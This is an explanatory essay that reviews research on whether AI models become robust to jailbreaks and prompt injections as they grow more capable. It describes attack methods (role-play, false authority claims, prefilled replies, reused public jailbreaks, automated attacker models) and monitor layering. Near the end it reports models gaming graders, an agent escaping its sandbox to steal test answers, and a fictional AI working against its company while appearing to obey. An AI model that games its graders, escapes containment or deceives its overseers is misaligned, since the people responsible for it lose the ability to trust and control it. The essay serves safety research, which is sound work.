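A comparison on the same target gives better evidence that automated attackers have overtaken people on some tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of an attacker model of that name, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. General capability explains only part of this gap. OpenAI built GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5 to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 without that training only roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single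 attack. It did better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

Attack training helped most on difficult tasks. In ten attempts to steal data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy cases, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A general capability benchmark would not have predicted this difference.

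Kurakin and colleagues then tested whether stronger automated attackers could succeed where the recorded human attacks now fail. They had four Gemini models attack seven targets in 100 scenarios, with Google's separate defenses switched off for the Gemini targets. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
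|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, did best against every target. Its success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash was more than double that of the next best attacker. With up to 320 attempts, it also succeeded against itself in 34% of scenarios. The other three attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a developer who had tested it only with them would have recorded no failures.

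Prompt injections differ from jailbreaks, and the attacker in these scenarios only wanted the model to take a harmless action that the user hadn't asked for. The general pattern among attackers still agrees with what Panfilov and colleagues found. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models skilled at injection also tend to be skilled at other kinds of hacking, since the models that did better on a test of exploiting software flaws were mostly better attackers too. That suggests a different ability from the social-science knowledge that predicted success at jailbreaking, although Kurakin and colleagues compared only five attackers.

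The capability gap explains the targets' results less well. When a model attacks itself, the gap is zero, so if only the gap mattered, the success rate would stay the same across generations. It fell from 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 18% for 3.7 Flash, rose to 27% for 3.8 Flash, and was 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. Over these generations, Gemini improved more as a target than as an attacker. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also score highly on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker broke each of them in more than 90% of scenarios. Gemini's improvement as a target therefore probably comes more from training against injections than from its general capability.

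## Why do equally capable frontier models differ so much in robustness?

Over a few generations, Gemini models became much harder to attack with prompt injections, while other models with high benchmark scores stayed easy to break. Robustness to jailbreaks varies just as much. The UK AI Security Institute timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked on it, while the later one took over seven hours and required a new attack.

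Other timings are evidence that the fortyfold rise in six months may be due to developers' own work rather than to models getting smarter. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, a difference that the model's general capability can't explain. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute attributes these differences to companies concentrating their defenses on biology, and to some companies investing far more in those defenses than others.

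Expert time is a rough measure because it depends on which attacks the testers already know. Testers also get better with practice, so the later model may have improved by more than the measured factor of forty.

### How well does a science score predict robustness?

The institute also compared robustness with scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and found an R² of 0.097. R² measures how much better a straight line predicts the results than their average does:

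R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the line) / (sum of squared errors using the average)

R² is 1 if the line predicts every model's robustness perfectly and 0 if it does no better than the average. Here it is 0.097, so the typical error is still about 95% as large as it would be without the science scores (√(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95).

The data came from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025). Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, in 44 scenarios. Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the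 chat.

Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and at least one of ten succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. The institute's R² measures how closely GPQA scores track the average success rate of attacks selected from the competition.

More capable models were slightly more robust, with clear exceptions. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o and considerably more capable, yet it was not correspondingly harder to attack. The comparison may also overstate the robustness of some newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were not in the competition, so they faced only attacks that people had developed on other models.

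An R² from so few models is imprecise. If it was based on 19 models, the data are compatible with anything from more capable models being slightly less robust to an R² of about 0.45 in their favor. However, Dziemian and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues later tested prompt injection and found correlations that give similar R² values, 0.10 and 0.08.

### What does it cost to break a flagship model?

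In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four developers' flagship models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 known techniques, such as role-plays, encodings and false claims of authority. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500.

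They tested the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests for that subject. They called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. An answer counted only if AI judges found it compliant, relevant and detailed enough.

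| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, while none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Judging errors can't explain a gap this large. When people checked 200 answers from two earlier Claude and GPT models, they found no successful jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

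The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. They cover the price of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they vary with the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. The technical report also gives a stricter estimate of $206, which allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably.

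The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, which sets a minimum on how long an attacker would have to search. Both of the stronger models have the same bound, so we can't use it to tell which is safer. By the stricter method, the gap between these models and Grok 4.5 is at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the subject, and the gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Pro is at least 24-fold to 46-fold. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

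The biology result suggests that even the developers of the two weaker models had protected the subject that worried them most. But the judges missed a third of the successful biology attacks in a check against human labels. At that rate, a perfect jailbreak would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The expert's combinations did reach the threshold on the older Grok 4.3, with ten universal biology jailbreaks, but none of them worked on Grok 4.5.

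Newer models were not always more robust in other subjects. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. It found none on the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 or on their successors.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. This omission matters most for the two models that resisted the attacks, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke defenses that had withstood fixed ones. Timm and colleagues also tested only chat, not agents with tools, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They present their test as a minimum standard, so a model that passes may still be easy to jailbreak in other ways.

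### A model that refuses everything until someone disguises the request

FAR.AI had found an even less robust model in May. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but with any of three simple attacks, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every subject.

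The easiest attack took about 15 minutes. Somebody had written it for an earlier DeepSeek model and shared it on social media, and it worked on the new one without changes. The other two relied on a false claim of special authority and on text inserted at the start of the model's reply, and took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not make its answers useless.

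DeepSeek-V4-Pro had clearly learned which requests to refuse, but disguising those requests easily got around its refusals. It would have earned a perfect score on a test that used only direct requests. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the model to draft harmful requests for its leaderboard.

### Do larger models from the same developer do better?

The most current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse in early December 2026. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security services. It also ran the competition that Zou and colleagues describe. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for new attacks.

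The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon came out within a day of both models.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Astra did slightly better than Sol, but the two OpenAI models were much closer to each other than to Gemini 4 Neon. Much of a model's robustness therefore seems to come from safeguards its developer applies to all its models. The sizes of Astra and Sol aren't public, and the small gap between them may be partly chance.

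These rates understate a persistent attacker's chance of success. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Results from F5, another company that sells security products, fit the same pattern. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) scored models in August on both security and general performance, with higher scores better on each:

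| Model | Performance | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9% | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 94.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.7% | 97.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% | 97.4 |

Haiku 4.5 had well under half of Fable 5's performance score but almost the same security score, and the second most capable model had the lowest security score. But all four security scores are near the top of the scale, so a harder test might show larger differences. F5 (2026) also reports that Grok 4.5 entered the ranking at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's results.

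Differences between developers remain large. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a similar spread from Scale AI, which also sells testing services. On 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%.

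### Where does the protection come from?

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and adds system-level classifiers and later checks for abuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. These classifiers may catch a disguised request that a text filter misses, because the model has to interpret the request before it can answer.

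Most users can't tell whether the model itself or outside moderation stopped a request. LatchBio, which tests models on biological tasks, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model, while the other models it studied relied mainly on outside moderation. xAI, which makes Grok, cites LatchBio as one of its evaluators. The finding does not show how well the refusals withstand jailbreaks.

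Suppose a model's training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier stops 95%. If they fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both (10% × 5%). If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the model's training, 5% succeed, and the training adds no protection beyond the classifier's. Combined defenses therefore work best when they have different weaknesses.

The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to misuse if it can process a language or code that its monitor can't. Classifiers for a single subject also leave other subjects exposed, which helps explain why the same model can take five hours to jailbreak on biology and ten minutes on another subject.

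In November 2026, an outside test caught one layer failing while another still worked. SecureBio, an organization that evaluates biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one benchmark that asks an agent to evade the screening companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. These were the refusal rates:

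| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI models before release, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Early GPT-6.2 Astra, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated GPT-6.2 Astra, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with all production safeguards | 100% |

With production safeguards on, the system blocked every request throughout the tests. Someone who tested only the safeguarded system would not have seen that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio notes that the advice could still apply to dangerous sequences.

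Capability hardly changed between these versions. All four pre-release versions in SecureBio's comparison scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of virology knowledge, counting only the questions they answered. Without biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the screening task, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Refusals fell from 100% to 2.1% and then recovered without any comparable change in ability. The benchmark consists of direct requests, so it measures ordinary refusal, and the updated model might still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

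OpenAI supplied the updated version on November 6, a week after SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings, and released the model on November 17. The finding mattered even though the classifiers had worked, because attackers may find ways around classifiers and developers sometimes switch them off for trusted customers.

Developers can also repair a closed model after release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that sends suspicious requests to an older model. F5 reports that the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time in Anthropic's tests, although it also flagged some legitimate coding requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later,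 so its good result came just after Anthropic had strengthened the product.

A jailbreak that a developer has fixed in one model can work again in the next. OpenAI therefore retests its new models with jailbreaks from earlier tests and uses automated attackers to try to find new ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have failed such a retest, because the public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked on it.

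Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of this kind of work. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defense with ChatGPT Agent that July. The researchers did not remove these layers one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes.

### Why is one R² 0.097 and another 0.83?

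Panfilov and colleagues, who had language models attack one another in conversation, reported an R² of 0.83 for a formula based on capability. That seems to contradict the institute's 0.097, but the two numbers come from very different comparisons:

| | UK AI Security Institute | Panfilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.097 | 0.83 |
| Measure of capability | The target's GPQA score | The gap between the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores |
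| Attackers | People, whose recorded attacks the researchers replayed | 22 language models of varying ability |
| Targets | Frontier models acting as agents | 29 chat models, including small open ones |
| Exclusions | None reported | Four early Llama models that were unusually hard to break |
| What counts as success | The agent breaks its rules | The model answers a harmful request |

The biggest difference is in the attackers. Panfilov and colleagues fit a separate line for each target, so the target's score only shifts that line sideways, and any other number would fit equally well. A high R² for such a line shows that more capable attackers succeed more often, but not whether more capable targets resist more.

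Three invented targets make this clearer:

| Target | Capability score | Success of a weak attacker | Medium attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Pine | 60% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Yew | 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

If the attackers' abilities are evenly spaced, a straight line fits each row with an R² of 1. Across the three targets, average attack success is 40%, 70% and 40%, so the targets' capability has an R² of 0. The same data give both values, depending on whether we compare attackers or targets.

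The choice of targets probably widens the gap as well. Frontier models have fairly similar abilities but very different safeguards, so capability explains less of the difference in their robustness. The institute's comparison also included the unusually robust Claude models, while Panfilov and colleagues left out their four unusually well-defended targets.

The measures of success differ too. An agent can break its rules because it mistakes an outsider's instructions for its user's, even if it would refuse a harmful request in a chat. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. The two results are compatible if stronger attackers do better against almost any model and each developer's safeguards determine how much stronger an attacker must be to succeed.

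## Does the evidence count against safety arriving by default?

Among frontier models, a developer's safeguards predict robustness better than general ability does. That looks bad for the default claim, but the evidence bears on some steps of the argument for it much more than on others. The argument runs like this:

1. More capable models understand better what is harmful and what their developers want.
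2. That understanding governs their behavior, even under attack.
3. So robustness rises with capability, without dedicated work.

There is good evidence that understanding grows with capability. With no attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 56% of harmful requests, the largest refused 98%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every one.

A model may understand that a request is harmful and still comply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from complete refusal to almost complete compliance under three simple attacks. A result from FAR.AI's leaderboard makes it less likely that the model had stopped recognizing the requests as harmful. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describes the result in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026). The researchers used one set of questions that asked for dangerous technical knowledge without giving a reason and another that stated an intention to harm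 people. Without a jailbreak, the models refused essentially all the questions that stated a harmful intention. With a jailbreak, the models were hardly any safer on those questions than on the others, even though a stated intention to harm is easy to recognize.

Gleave also finds that jailbroken models tend to spell out the harmful plan in their reasoning before carrying it out, and that attackers have great difficulty preventing this. The models apparently detect the harm but still comply.

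Other jailbreaks work by changing the model's conclusion. Gleave gives the example of a model that concludes it should help with anthrax because the user claims to work for the US government. The model is acting on its understanding, but it has misjudged the user. Longer reasoning should help with such mistakes, as it did for OpenAI's o1 models on tasks with clear rules, but this approach depends on someone having written the rules.

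A model can also understand that a request is dangerous and still not refuse it, even with no attacker involved. Before its release, GPT-6.2 Astra almost stopped refusing one set of dangerous requests. If refusal can change that much while knowledge stays the same, it is not surprising that capability and robustness correlate only weakly among frontier models.

### Three versions of the claim

People who expect safety by default may mean any of three things:

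- Strong form: a capable enough model is robust with no safety training at all.
- Conditional form: the same safety training goes further in a larger or more capable model.
- Relative form: models outgrow any attacker whose ability stays fixed.

A simple formula, extending the one for the capability gap, keeps them apart:

logit(attack success rate) = d × A − a × C − b × S − c × C × S + constant

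A is the attacker's ability, C the target's capability and S the amount of safety work on the target. The lowercase letters set how much each one matters. The strong form requires a to be large enough that attacks fail even when S is 0. The conditional form requires c to be above 0. The relative form requires only that attack success falls as C rises while A stays the same.

Comparisons between released models can't easily separate these, because developers usually do more safety work on more capable models. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 1 and c is 0, and each extra unit of capability comes with 0.8 units of safety work. The logit then falls by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for each unit of capability. A researcher who ignored the safety work would attribute the whole improvement to capability, which produced only a fifth of it.

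Taken literally, the strong form of the claim is false. Attackers succeeded on every request against the base version of Tulu 3, which had no safety training. That test is a little unfair, since the model hadn't been trained on what to refuse. Tasks whose right answers don't depend on safety training are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. Larger classifiers resisted attack much better when judging film reviews, but not when judging the length of words. Gleave reported in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) that attack success on spam classification fell from around 90% to 10% over a thousandfold increase in model size. The improvement was uneven, and Howe and colleagues found one spam classifier easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size.

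Greater capability may even remove an accidental protection, the loss of accuracy that jailbreaking can cause. When researchers at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them, the accuracy of the answers fell by up to 92%. Gleave contrasts this with recent work at Anthropic that found almost no such loss in some newer models, so an attacker who jailbreaks one of these models gets nearly all of its ability.

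The evidence better supports the conditional claim that scale improves robustness when models also get safety or adversarial training. Safety-trained Qwen2.5 models became steadily more robust with size, and larger models better resisted attack strings placed a short distance from where they appeared in adversarial training. Gleave gave this kind of generalization as a reason to choose a larger model even if it starts out hardly more robust. But HarmBench's chat models showed no trend between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and adversarial training improved small and large classifiers at similar rates. The effect is probably real in some settings, but developers can't count on it.

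A cleaner test would give the same safety training to models of very different capability. Panfilov and colleagues considered this for their 29 targets but decided it would cost too much and not represent real products. They instead gave every target the same safety instructions in its prompt, so the targets still differed in their training.

Their results are still the best evidence for the relative form. The R² of 0.83 relates each target's MMLU-Pro score to the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. Because this is a comparison between targets, differences between attackers can't account for it. The targets, which ran from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's o3, varied much more in ability than the frontier models behind the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 0.097.

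Even so, Panfilov and colleagues define a target's defensive capability as the extent of its safety tuning, and don't treat general capability as the cause of robustness. They use MMLU-Pro as a proxy because developers don't publish how much compute they use for safety, so C in the formula above partly stands in for S. The four Llama models they excluded, which were weak but hard to break, suggest how far C and S can diverge.

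The relative form is also less reassuring than it seems, because attackers improve. Three older Gemini models never injected instructions into Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon succeeded against itself in 34% of scenarios. People will also try harder when there is more to gain. Gleave argued in 2024 that larger models are harder to exploit but more valuable to exploit, so the balance between attackers and defenders stays about the same.

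### Superhuman play with a hole in it

All three forms assume that a model's general skill carries over to inputs that someone has chosen to defeat it. Ordinary benchmarks measure the average case, while an attacker looks for the worst case:

average failure rate = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × fail(x)

attacker's success = the largest fail(x) among the inputs the attacker can find

P(x) is how often input x comes up in normal use, and fail(x) is the chance that the model fails on it. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. If all prompts are equally common, the model is right 99.9999% of the time, but an attacker who can find one of the failing prompts succeeds every time.

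The game of Go provides an unusually clear example. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

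The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring is safe until it can no longer be saved. Expert players learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and the same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs. Gleave discussed these flaws in *Exploitable by Default* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

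KataGo has no competing objectives of the kind that jailbreaks exploit. Its developers trained it only to play well, and it loses the game if it loses the ring, so weak safety training or a badly written rule can't explain the failure. KataGo's enormous skill did not extend to a situation that almost never arises in ordinary play.

The flaw was hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The classifiers trained against GCG suffixes failed in a similar way when the string appeared at the start of the text.

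The Go results count heavily against the strong form of the claim, since few systems have exceeded human skill by so much. They are weaker evidence about a whole AI product. The attacker could train for as long as needed against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas a company can notice a jailbreak and fix it. KataGo also has to make a move in every position, however strange, while an assistant can decline a doubtful request, and its developer can accept some needless refusals.

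### What did the optimists predict?

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020), the best-known argument with "default" in its name, asks whether AI might end up with human values if developers just kept scaling up and using whatever seemed to work. Wentworth put the chance at about 10%, a more modest claim than the title suggests.

The argument for safety arriving by default starts from the observation that a network trained only to predict often develops a simple internal feature for "tree", because the concept summarizes what matters about a tree from a distance. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that such networks would also develop a simple representation of human values, but has since become less sure that values are that kind of concept.

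Something must also make the AI act on the concept. Human feedback is only a rough proxy for what people value, and a model might learn to satisfy the proxy instead. Wentworth hoped the feedback would happen to be good enough to point towards human values, but too noisy for the model to work out exactly how people had produced it. He put the chance of success at this step at 10–20% if the AI had the concept. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, in line with the overall estimate.

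This is the same division as between understanding and behavior, and the jailbreak results fit Wentworth's guess about where the difficulty lies. Wentworth also thought alignment by this route was "unlikely to be highly reliable or robust to scale". The plan was to get one good AI and have it design better methods for its successors.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes a much bolder prediction about jailbreaks, although its forecasters are otherwise deeply worried. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month and is their best guess at the near future. In July 2027, the company releases Agent-3-mini, a model that is "extremely robust to jailbreaks". Panfilov and colleagues cite the scenario as a forecast that jailbreaking will become impossible, and point out that it offers no empirical evidence. "Extremely robust" is a somewhat weaker claim than impossible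 to jailbreak, and the protection holds only while the model runs on the company's servers. When an outside tester fine-tunes Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, it gives alarmingly effective instructions.

The scenario doesn't explain where this robustness comes from. Three months earlier, the company's safety team was paying less attention to misuse because it expected to keep the full Agent-3 in-house. That makes the robustness look like a by-product of capability. But the team also trains its models to reason about written rules and attacks them to find weaknesses, so the scenario fits the conditional form at least as well.

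In the scenario, resistance to jailbreaks doesn't make the models trustworthy. Agent-3 learns to do what looks good to the company, and its successor, Agent-4, works against the company while appearing to obey. Kokotajlo and colleagues believe that the original network understands human concepts fairly well, and that later training to succeed at difficult tasks distorts how it uses them.

### Isn't a jailbroken model just obeying someone?

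If a model can resist jailbreaks and still have bad aims, a model that gives in to jailbreaks may have none. Nora Belrose, a co-author of the first Go paper, and Quintin Pope make a version of this point in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

Belrose and Pope reject jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". In their view, a person is in control both when the developer trains the model to act one way and when the user then prompts it to act another. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks objected that this point was hard to understand, and another reader replied that the AI is not jailbreaking itself. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical response, accepts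 that people worried about extinction don't rest their case on jailbreaks.

A successful jailbreak is weak evidence about a model's own aims. If a model explains how to make a weapon after an elaborate role-play, its safeguards are poor, but it doesn't necessarily have the goal of getting the weapon built. The claim that safety arrives by default is about safe behavior, though, and an attack harms its victims just as much if the model was only following instructions. A developer also lacks the control it needs if the model obeys whoever typed last.

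Jailbreaks may still be evidence of what training has achieved. Answering a question after the 2024 talk, Gleave suggested that two things go wrong in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model, which scores answers in place of a person, doesn't capture people's preferences accurately. The assistant then learns a shallow version of what the reward model did capture. A shallow habit of refusing could fail in unfamiliar situations, even ones that no one designed to break it.

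A more direct reply to Belrose and Pope is that one AI system can attack another without any person intending it. Reinforcement learning favors answers that the reward model scores highly, so if some of those answers are bad, training will tend to find them. This search is guided by feedback, much like the search for a jailbreak, and its target is the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against one of these imitators, the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell, even as the imitator's score kept rising. With larger imitators, the large reward model's score rose further before falling, but it still fell.

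In two of Howe and colleagues' tasks, a classifier judged which of two conversations was more helpful or less harmful, the kind of comparison developers use to train reward models. Attackers could overturn those judgments too, and greater model size either helped only somewhat or did not clearly help.

Weak oversight would be a particular problem for the long-term plan in Belrose and Pope's essay, in which each generation of controllable AI helps control the next. Ryan Greenblatt argued in the same discussion that the plan works if each generation can align the next one fairly strongly. It may not work if people can only keep each generation from causing a catastrophe while getting useful work out of it.

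This plan also shifts the capability advantage to the potential attacker, because an older model oversees a newer, more capable one. Panfilov and colleagues studied deliberate jailbreaking, not oversight, but nothing in their results suggests that a weaker overseer has an advantage.

The reply has limited force because a developer has more control over training than over its users. It can penalize the assistant for drifting too far from its starting point, stop training early, or collect new human ratings and update the reward model. Also, the assistant is adapting to a reward model that scores its answers, while most jailbreak tests measure whether a chat model refuses a request. Fable 5's good result on FAR.AI's leaderboard is therefore almost no evidence of how robust Anthropic's reward models are.

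Models do exploit their graders in practice. *AI 2027* cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and were caught partly because they wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. In 2026, an OpenAI agent under test broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to its test. Gleave regards that mainly as a failure of containment and monitoring, since OpenAI had removed the model's cyber safeguards. In both cases the models were under pressure to score well, and nobody was trying to jailbreak them. The cases are better evidence for the reply's general point, that AI systems exploit weaknesses in whatever judges them, than for any inference from jailbreak success rates to a model's aims.

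### Why one pessimist changed position

For several years after the first Go attack, Gleave still expected attackers to keep their advantage, and the 2024 talk described offense as heavily dominant. By 2026, Gleave thought defense could win "with the right technologies", at least when an attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation.

The main reason is that a slightly altered picture has to fool an image classifier only once, whereas a harmful project requires the model to understand what the attacker wants and cooperate for thousands of tokens while other systems monitor its input, reasoning and output. Suppose a project takes ten steps and a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each one. The attacker gets through all ten undetected with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%.

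An attacker can undo much of that by trying repeatedly. With 50 independent attempts, the same attacker has about a 76% chance of getting through at least once. The defender therefore also needs to limit attempts, which Gleave considers a weak spot because banned users can cheaply buy new accounts. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which attackers would lose with each ban.

Developers can also respond faster than before, because retraining a separate classifier is quicker and cheaper than retraining a large model. Gleave estimates that an expert needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models, and that developers soon block it once it is widely used. Some developers also add a wide safety margin. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

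Such margins are much harder to maintain in cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful work look alike. According to Gleave, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model.

Almost everything on Gleave's list is dedicated safety work. The partial exception is reasoning in readable text, which developers adopted largely to make models more capable but which also helps monitors. If a developer could have only one defense, Gleave would choose monitoring the model's reasoning and output. But developers could lose the ability to monitor reasoning by training models to reason in a form that people can't read. At a recent FAR.AI workshop, even a proposal that developers notify one another before doing so met resistance.

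Davies was less hopeful in December 2025, saying that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries and that attacks would grow more complex. The two may differ partly because they have different attackers in mind, since Gleave also doubts that current defenses would stop a nation state. Both attribute the progress so far to developers' effort.

Gleave puts the existential risk from AI over the next few decades at roughly 10%. Gleave thinks careful engineering, a good safety culture and proper testing before release could lower it to something like 1% without a research breakthrough. Belrose and Pope put the risk at about 1% in 2023, but Gleave expects it to fall that low only if developers take these steps.
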